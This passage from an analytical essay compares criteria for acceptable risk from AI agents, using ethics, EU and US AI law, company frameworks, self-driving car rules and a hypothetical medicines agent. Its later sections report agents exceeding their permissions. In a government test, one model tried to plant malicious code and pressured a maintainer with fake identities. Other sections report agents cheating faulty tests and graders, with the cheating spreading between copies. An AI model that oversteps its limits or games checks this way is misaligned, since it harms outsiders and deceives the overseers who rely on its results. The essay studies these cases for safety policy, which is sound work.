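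Rüger calls this move ad hoc, because ex post contractualists could rescue their own theory in the same way. This is a fair criticism of contractualism as a complete theory, but regulators already combine limits on individual risk with other criteria. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) similarly thinks that ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many conflicts between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, even if it cannot supply a whole ethics of risk.

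Another objection comes from Endörfer (2025), who argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims of risky but socially beneficial practices should receive reasonable compensation. Telling a bereaved family that the agent was a good bet for the user does not explain what the company owes them now.

### People who never used the agent

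Some victims may never have used the agent. Suppose it refills prescriptions so early that pharmacies run out of a scarce medicine, and a patient who has never signed up dies waiting for it. Expected-utility reasoning counts this death the same as any other. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, criticises such reasoning for not distinguishing morally between taking a risk for one's own advantage and exposing someone else to the same risk.

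In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. In his view, exposing someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic might qualify, since even people who never drive benefit from deliveries and ambulances.

To justify the patient's risk under this criterion, the company would have to show that people who don't use the agent also gain from it, for instance because it leaves doctors more time to see them. Benefits to the agent's users would not be enough, and neither would a very low risk, although that usually satisfies HSE. Kidney patients in Deployment B do use the agent, but the company would still have to show that the arrangement was fair to them and left them better off.

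Hansson's criterion explains why another person's safety is not enough to justify a risk, but its result depends on how broadly a regulator defines the system. If the system is modern medicine as a whole, nearly everybody benefits, and the company could excuse almost any risk. If it is only the agent's refill feature, people who don't use it may gain nothing, and even a tiny risk to them would violate their rights. A workable version would probably require that people gain from AI health services overall and that the company remove risks that contribute nothing to those gains, such as the risk from refilling prescriptions too early.

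### When nobody knows who is vulnerable

Deployment B is harder to judge if nobody can tell in advance which users are vulnerable. Suppose the 100,000 kidney patients have no symptoms and no diagnosis. For any user it can name, the company would estimate a 1 in 100 chance of impaired kidneys, and so a risk of death of 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000. But users who do have impaired kidneys still face a risk of 1 in 100. Both figures are correct. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, shows that a policy can appear to be in everybody's interest or against somebody's interest, depending on how we identify the people affected.

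Regulators choose a description by convention, but moral philosophers disagree about which is right. Frick would use the 1 in 10,000 figure as long as identifying the vulnerable people was impossible or unreasonably expensive. Deployment B would then be as acceptable as Deployment A.

Rüger thinks this conclusion is a serious problem for Frick. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 people in separate glass boxes, 25 of which are extra-strong. You must choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurement. On a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5.

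If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each person has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Letting the villain shoot at that box gives everyone an expected value of 25/26 × 10 = 9.62, while the alternative gives everyone 9.52. Frick's view therefore requires you to let one person die to spare 25 others a much smaller harm, although the only change is that you can't see into the boxes.

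Steuwer would instead use the 1 in 100 figure, because the vulnerable users are already particular people even if nobody can name them. He gives the example of a doctor with two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. The doctor doesn't know who has which disease and must give both the same treatment. Deborah and Eric have identical prospects when the doctor identifies them by name. But the doctor knows that any treatment will help one and harm the other, so he should not pretend that their interests agree.

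Steuwer's view depends on whether existing facts already determine who will be harmed or chance has yet to decide it. If the agent was bound to misread certain labels, the users with those labels were already certain to be harmed in Deployment A, and their complaints would be far stronger than complaints based on a 1 in 10,000 risk. Rüger doubts that truly random events exist and thinks a moral theory should not depend on them.

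In *Names that contain multitudes*, Mahtani's practical advice to policymakers is to consider how else they could describe the people affected and whether that would change the decision. Her more formal proposal counts a policy as better for everyone only if that holds under every suitable description. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this would rule out random selection as a fair device. Everyone may have an equal chance in a lottery, for example, but the person described as "the holder of the losing ticket" is certain to lose.

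Learning who is vulnerable does not by itself make their deaths worse. Rüger imagines two vaccines, each of which will fail for a different group of 1,000 unknown children. If doctors choose one at random and then learn which children it will fail, he sees no reason to switch, because just as many would die with the other vaccine. In the same way, if the company's only alternative was an agent that endangered a different 1% of users, knowing who was at risk would give it no reason to prefer either agent.

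The company's cost of protecting people is what usually changes. Suppose a yearly kidney test costs $20 per user, and having pharmacists check doses for the 100,000 patients it identifies costs another $500 per patient. The total is $250 million a year, with $200 million for tests and $50 million for dose checks. If this prevents 900 of the 1,000 deaths, the cost per death prevented is about $278,000, well below the official value of roughly $3 million.

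Users who don't know the state of their kidneys should want this test. It would cost each of them $25 a year and cut their risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a reduction worth about $270 at the official value. Frick's reasoning about one person therefore supports testing here, and the company could not defend Deployment B by saying it didn't know who was vulnerable. Even with the test, the kidney patients would face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the British limit for the public.

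The test would also end the users' common interest in paying for the pharmacists, which benefits everybody until the results are known. Afterwards, 9.9 million users would know they will gain nothing from the checks, and the company would have to justify charging them by what it owes the other 100,000.

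## How AI laws and company policies define acceptable risk

The main laws on advanced AI in the EU, California and New York mostly leave developers to choose and explain their own criteria for acceptable risk. None sets a numerical limit on average harm, on any one person's risk or on how often large accidents may happen. The laws also do not settle whether a company may offset a higher risk to one user with a lower risk to another.

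### "Judged to be acceptable"

The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in certain sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and AI built into some regulated products. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9*, on risk management, requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then reduce them until the remaining, or "residual", risk is "judged to be acceptable".

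The article does not define "acceptable" or set a numerical limit, but it requires the risk from each hazard, as well as the system's overall risk, to be acceptable. For the medicines agent, wrong doses for kidney patients and bad updates would be separate hazards, so the company could not use a low risk from one to offset a high risk from the other. But it could still average the risk from wrong doses over all 10 million users and report a risk of 1 in 10,000. Providers must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. This should draw attention to the kidney patients, but it does not limit their risk.

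Providers must also test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. One death per 10 million tasks and a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed user would both be such thresholds. An expected-cost budget could therefore satisfy this requirement if it suited the system's purpose.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the design and development of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible". Like the EU's wording for medical devices, this phrase doesn't mention cost. Another paragraph of the article refers to an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading "acceptable" in light of proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), but Article 9 contains no test that compares cost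 with safety.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which could include the medicines agent, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date for the sensitive areas was 2 August 2026 until the EU amended the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

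Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law, so these standards could eventually define "acceptable" more precisely. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

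### The EU's code for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers "systemic risks" and requires every signatory to assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

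Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but the chapter doesn't require them to use numbers. They can give a score such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

To decide whether these four risks are acceptable, a developer divides each into measurable tiers. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, although it may add risk estimates, and at least one tier must be beyond the model's present level. The developer then has to justify why its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also include a safety margin to allow for:

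- abilities that improve after the assessment
- tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do
- safeguards that people get around or switch off

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed. It must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, and assess it again. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could both follow the code even if one accepted a far greater chance of disaster than the other.

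The main check is a report that the developer must send to the EU's AI Office, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and describing the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. How strict the code is therefore depends partly on how well the AI Office can challenge these explanations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

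### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk".

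The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
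- evade the control of its developer or user

Unlike HSE's criterion for chemical sites, which also starts at about 50 people, the law sets no maximum frequency and leaves the developer to decide what likelihood is unacceptable.

The law would probably not cover any of the three deployments, even if a large frontier developer ran the agent. No single incident in Deployment A or B is large enough, and the accidental dosing fault in Deployment C does not involve a weapon, a deliberate crime or an escape from control. Product safety law might still apply. The narrow definition makes sense for a law about dangers specific to advanced models, but it is not suitable as a general standard for large accidents.

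The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. A developer must describe its approach "in detail" in its framework, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for each later violation, if it fails to follow that framework. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so more specific requirements may follow.

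Fining companies for breaking their own promises may discourage them from making precise ones. If a developer promises to keep the yearly chance of a particular disaster below 1 in 10,000, officials can examine its estimate, but they have much less to examine if it promises only to keep risks "acceptable". A legal minimum for what the framework must contain would reduce the incentive to be vague.

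### What the companies have promised

Most developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set one for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

A capability is only a proxy for risk. It shows that a harm is possible, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that it often does not account for outside factors, such as the threat landscape, that affect how likely the harm is. The number of users also matters. A company might set a threshold for any agent that can change a prescription without a pharmacist. The medicines agent would cross it in all three deployments because it has the same authority in each, so the threshold would not distinguish between them.

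In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%.

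These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The assessors took their criteria from a risk-management framework that some of them helped to write, so a low score partly reflects disagreement about what a framework should contain. But the finding on risk tolerance is hard to dismiss, because readers can check whether a document states a maximum risk.

| | Limit on average harm | Limit on one person's risk | Limit on large accidents |
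|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | None | None, but providers must consider vulnerable groups | None |
| EU Code of Practice | None | None | No number; developers define tiers, mostly by capability |
| California SB 53 | None | None | States a size (more than 50 people or $1 billion) but no probability |
| New York RAISE Act | None | None | Same as California |
| Most company frameworks | None | None | No probability; capability thresholds trigger safeguards |

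### Should developers state a maximum risk?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, made the first full case for explicit risk limits. A risk threshold defines how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

Some consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. A single risk scale can also cover different dangers, so a company can notice if it is accepting far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily see how much. A published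 figure would also let them see whether the company later relaxed its standards.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Take an invented limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a deadly attack that a model makes possible. Suppose 20 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if it had no safeguards. The yearly risk without safeguards is about 20 × 1/1,000 = 2%. To meet the limit, the safeguards must stop this proportion of the attacks that would otherwise succeed:

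1 − 0.0001/0.02 = 99.5%

If each person's chance of success were 1 in 100, the safeguards would have to stop 99.95%, so their permitted failure rate would be ten times lower. Few developers would know which estimate is right, and a developer in a hurry to release its model would have a reason to choose the lower one. A capability test at least measures something the developer can observe.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk, and that direct estimates of risk should have more influence if they become more reliable.

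This is a sensible compromise, since the calculation above is useful even when its inputs are uncertain. To do it, the developer must state how many attackers it expects and how well its safeguards must work, and others can then dispute those assumptions. Later proposals make the link more exact. Under the risk-management framework used in the December 2025 assessment, a measurable sign of danger triggers a measurable standard for safeguards, and risk modelling must show that meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk within the stated tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues also cite recent work on quantitative risk tiers and on modelling how an attack or accident would unfold.

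Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them. The EU's code only partly closes this gap because it allows non-numerical estimates of probability and severity. Both kinds of threshold are also hard to apply to some harms. For example, Ziosi and colleagues note that tests of a model's abilities are a poor guide to violations of fundamental rights, and that researchers still disagree about how to express such harms as risks.

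### At least as good as what exists

A regulator can avoid choosing a maximum risk by comparing a new system with an old one. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall"), which comes from French railways and requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

GAMAB is practical because engineers can study the existing system's record, and it becomes stricter as technology improves. But the word "overall" allows lower risk for some people to offset higher risk for others. Suppose the medicines agent in Deployment B replaced a human service that caused 1,200 deaths a year, spread evenly over the 10 million users. The agent causes 1,000, so it does better overall, but the kidney patients' yearly risk of death would rise from about 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 100.

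AI developers often make a similar comparison using marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. This reasoning is strongest for misuse, because withholding dangerous instructions prevents little harm if anyone can already find them elsewhere. But the baseline is difficult to choose. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

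A baseline that moves with each release can let risk build up unnoticed, which the researchers call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose the medicines company treats a 5% increase in deaths over the previous version as negligible. After ten versions, yearly deaths could rise from 1,000 to 1,000 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 1,630, even though each increase counted as negligible. Comparing models with competitors' can have the same effect across an industry, because one careless release lowers the standard for everyone else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found several companies that measured risk relative to competitors.

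Under the EU's code, a model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it scores no higher on relevant capability tests, creates no materially different danger and gives no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. Small increases in capability are allowed if they do not materially increase the risk. The developer of such a model may skip outside evaluation and some reporting.

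A reference model can be one that was on the market before the code was published, as long as the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model need not have passed the code's full assessment. The code limits drift by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty and, if a reference model loses its status, by giving the developer six months to replace it or complete the full requirements. Drift is still possible if a developer keeps replacing its reference with a slightly more capable model that has passed.

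The baseline in the code's security rules moves more explicitly, because the rules exempt any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable for preventing theft, since a thief would gain little from an exempt model, but the exemption will cover more powerful models as downloadable ones improve.

California and New York chose a steadier baseline. Their laws exclude risks from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model these laws regulate. A developer therefore cannot defend a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too. OpenAI's 2025 biology threshold similarly measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline prevents gradual drift, but it may eventually become outdated.

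### Safer than a human driver

Comparisons between AI and human safety are most developed for automated vehicles. In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that automated driving was justifiable only if it was expected to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers now call this criterion a positive risk balance.

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that lower average risk is not enough, because it can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Pedestrians would bear this added risk even if they never used the cars.

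Koopman and Widen also object that judging safety by an average can excuse negligence. A person who runs a red light and injures somebody cannot escape liability by pointing to years of careful driving. They think a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care on each occasion, with its manufacturer responsible for any breach.

Crash data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, partly ease the concern about vulnerable people. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes causing injury were 92% less frequent for pedestrians and 82% less frequent for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries were 85% less frequent. At least in these cities, the cars do not seem to have protected their passengers at the expense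 of people outside.

These figures do not rule out a higher risk for a smaller group, such as wheelchair users, and they are too limited to show whether the death rate is lower. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

Crash data are poor evidence about negligence. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Passing a bus without hitting anybody doesn't raise the injury rate, so a company can have a very low injury rate and still break a rule that protects children.

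British law uses more than one test to decide whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall. A self-driving vehicle must also have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, whether or not it hurts anyone. The Act does not put a number on "acceptably low", so the authorities still have to judge what qualifies.

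UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, comes closer to a rule that applies to each event. An active system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation's guidance uses models of a competent human driver to help determine which collisions were preventable. A manufacturer cannot offset a preventable collision with millions of safe miles, but it does not have to promise that its cars will never crash.

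## Which criteria fit AI agents with millions of users

A self-driving car does one job, and its crashes are usually obvious. An AI agent does many jobs for very different people, runs in many copies that share the same software, and can harm people who have never used it. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that each of these features matters in practice, but developers publish little about how often agents cause serious harm in ordinary use.

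### Differences between users

By August 2026 more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report. With that many users, even a rare problem affects a lot of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
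|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The first two percentages therefore amounted to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out.

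These figures measure distress, which ChatGPT may have had no part in causing. But they show how an average over messages can give little weight to vulnerable people's conversations, where a mistake would be most dangerous. Somebody in a crisis also sends ordinary messages, so the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is about a seventh of the share of users who show such signs.

OpenAI tested a new model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader judged 91% of its responses satisfactory, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that error rates on hard cases do not represent ordinary use, so the 9% failure rate does not measure how often people in crisis receive a bad answer.

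The amount of use varies too. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, while fewer than 2% used it for over three hours at a stretch, more than 12 times the daily average.

Protecting a vulnerable group can be difficult even when a developer has identified it. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The parent accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers' organisation, Common Sense Media, says some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, a teenager can go without working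 alerts for the first few hours.

### Harm to people outside the service

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

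The maintainer had never agreed to take part, and an average over an agent's users would leave out such people. A limit on individual risk covers them only if assessors include hypothetical outsiders as well as hypothetical users. The problem extends beyond tests, as AISI (2026) notes, because people increasingly use models for long, unsupervised tasks.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will avoid harming outsiders just because it can recognise the harm.

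Models took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs in AISI's test, but this overall rate describes none of the main models well. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their combined 44.

A rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity for harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of what a model did, and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But only about 2% of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look. An earlier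 search covered 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have reached the internet, and found three of the four cases, or 1 in 47,000. Using the lower rate for an agent with internet access would repeat the mistake in HSE's hang-gliding example.

Neither rate describes how agents behave when customers use them. To assess that, a regulator would need to know how often agents take harmful or irreversible actions, as a share of the times they could. Developers do not routinely publish this figure.

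### Failures that spread between copies

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead others. A shared supplier can also cause related failures. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

Agents can also influence one another. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

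Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. For the model that took part in most of the experiments, the results depended heavily on what an agent saw first:

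| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Over the next three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating at the end.

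These results make it risky to estimate how often agents will fail together by multiplying their separate failure rates. If four agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all four would cheat about once in 42,000 attempts. But if a check accepts one agent's cheat and each of the other three then has a 94% chance of copying it, all three will copy it about 83% of the time.

The experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The spread of cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

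Cheating can also start without anyone planting it. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematics problems, and one discovered how to fool the grader. According to Import AI (2026), the trick spread through a shared library of successful work, and other agents later challenged it. Within about an hour and a half, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Only 14% of the agents cheated, but they corrupted the results of the whole project.

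It is often unclear how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without it. The degree of influence matters for prevention, because removing the board would not stop those agents. It matters less for a limit on large accidents, because many agents fail together in either case.

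### What testing can show

If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For the medicines agent, this gives:

| Claim to support | Failure-free evidence needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
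| Fewer than 1 death per 10 million tasks, over all users | 30 million tasks | About a day |
| Fewer than 1 death per 100,000 tasks, for kidney patients | 300,000 of their tasks | About a day |
| Kidney patients are within the British limit for the public | 30 million of their tasks | More than three and a half months |
| Fewer than 1 disastrous update per 100 years | 300 years | 300 years |
| Updates that kill 100,000 people are within the British line | 30 million years | 30 million years |

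The test in the second row would reveal Deployment B's risk to kidney patients. If one in 100,000 of these patients' tasks is fatal, a sample of 300,000 such tasks has a 95% chance of including a death. If the company cannot identify these patients, it needs a sample of 30 million tasks from all users for the same chance, because 99% of the tasks come from people who face no risk.

Small tests can expose common failures but cannot rule out rare ones. A dozen accounts that produced no alerts were enough to suggest that ChatGPT's parental alerts work less than a quarter of the time in similar conditions. AISI's test found no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but that result is compatible with a rate of nearly 7%.

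Harms other than death are harder to test for because people disagree about what counts as a failure. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, nobody could show that harmful responses occur less than once in 10 million conversations.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. In Deployment C, all the tasks in a year depend on the same updates, so billions of safe tasks provide only one year of evidence. The company has to argue from the system's design instead, and test the safeguards that would catch a bad update.

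A company could test its monitoring by planting a fault in each of 29 trial updates. If it caught all 29, the company could be 95% confident that the monitoring misses fewer than 1 in 10 such faults. Catching about 300 in a row would support a limit of 1 in 100. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

Staged release provides better evidence. A bad update in Deployment C kills 1% of the people who receive it, so there is a 95% chance of at least one death among the first 300. If the first group has 1,150 people, the chance that nobody in it dies is about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying this by the 1 in 100 yearly chance of a bad update reduces the risk of 100,000 deaths to about 1 in 10 million a year, which matches the British line.

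About a dozen people in the first group would still die if the update was faulty. Pharmacists could prevent most of these deaths by checking every dose in that group, and the fault would then show up in the errors they blocked. The calculation also assumes that the harm appears before the next stage and that somebody traces it to the update. A fault that stays dormant until a certain date would break the first assumption. The company would therefore also need limits that work even if nobody spots the fault, such as maximum doses enforced by the pharmacy's own software. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that containment should not depend on a model complying with its boundaries.

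### How each criterion judges the deployments

| Criterion | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost budget | Just meets it | Just meets it | Just meets it | Tests on typical tasks |
| CVaR, worst 10% of tasks | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | Tests on typical tasks |
| No chance of any death | Fails | Fails | Fails | No test is long enough |
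| Individual risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year | Just meets it | 100 times the limit | Just meets it | Tests on each group that the company can identify |
| British limit on accidents that kill 50 or more | Meets it | Meets it | 50 times the limit | Design, staged release and tests of safeguards |
| Reasonable practicability | Fails until users confirm their medicines | Fails until pharmacists check kidney patients' doses | Fails until the company stages its updates | Costs and benefits of possible safeguards |

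The verdicts in the last row depend on the invented costs. If doctors had already identified the kidney patients, checking their doses would cost about $56,000 per death prevented, and more if the company also had to pay for kidney tests.

### Keeping the average alone

The reasons for relying on the average are mostly practical. Developers already know how to train for it, the medicines company could test it in a day, and the company would not need to find out who is vulnerable. The average also counts every death equally.

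Extra limits could also increase deaths if companies met them by refusing to help. For example, the company could meet an individual limit in Deployment B by banning kidney patients. If those patients returned to a human service whose errors killed 3 in 100 of them a year, their deaths would rise from 1,000 a year to 3,000.

Harmful refusals are a serious danger, but an average budget doesn't prevent them. The budget covers only the deaths the agent causes, so banning kidney patients would make the agent look perfect by that measure too. To discourage such refusals, the company would have to count what happens to the people it turns away, whichever criterion it used.

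The average also gives the company no reason to look for the problems in Deployments B and C. It is still useful as a training target and a check on total harm, but it is not enough to justify releasing an agent to millions of people.

### Capping individual risk

A cap on individual risk would make the company deal with Deployment B. It would also protect heavy users, and outsiders if assessors include them. Its main weakness is that it allows 1,000 deaths a year in Deployment A and does nothing about the shared fault in Deployment C.

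It can also be intrusive. Suppose a program detects 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, a million users include 1,500 who show these signs. The program flags 1,350 of them, along with nearly 10,000 other people, so almost nine out of ten alerts are false. If the agent refused to help anyone the program flagged, most of the people it turned away would not be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false alarms.

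Checking the alerts by hand means strangers read private conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

A company can avoid some of this intrusion by testing the agent on hypothetical people. It could write realistic records for patients with impaired kidneys and see what doses the agent chooses. The results would depend on the quality of the invented records, but they could reveal a problem before release. The cap is easier to justify when the agent already needs the relevant information, as it does with kidney function, than when the company would have to infer something private, such as a mental illness.

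A limit on deaths alone would also miss most of what can go wrong with a general-purpose agent, which might empty someone's bank account or delete a business's records. Regulators could add caps for serious injury or severe financial loss. A company could monitor trends in harms that are hard to define, such as emotional reliance, and provide safeguards, but a precise cap on them would suggest more certainty than the evidence supports.

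### Capping simultaneous harm

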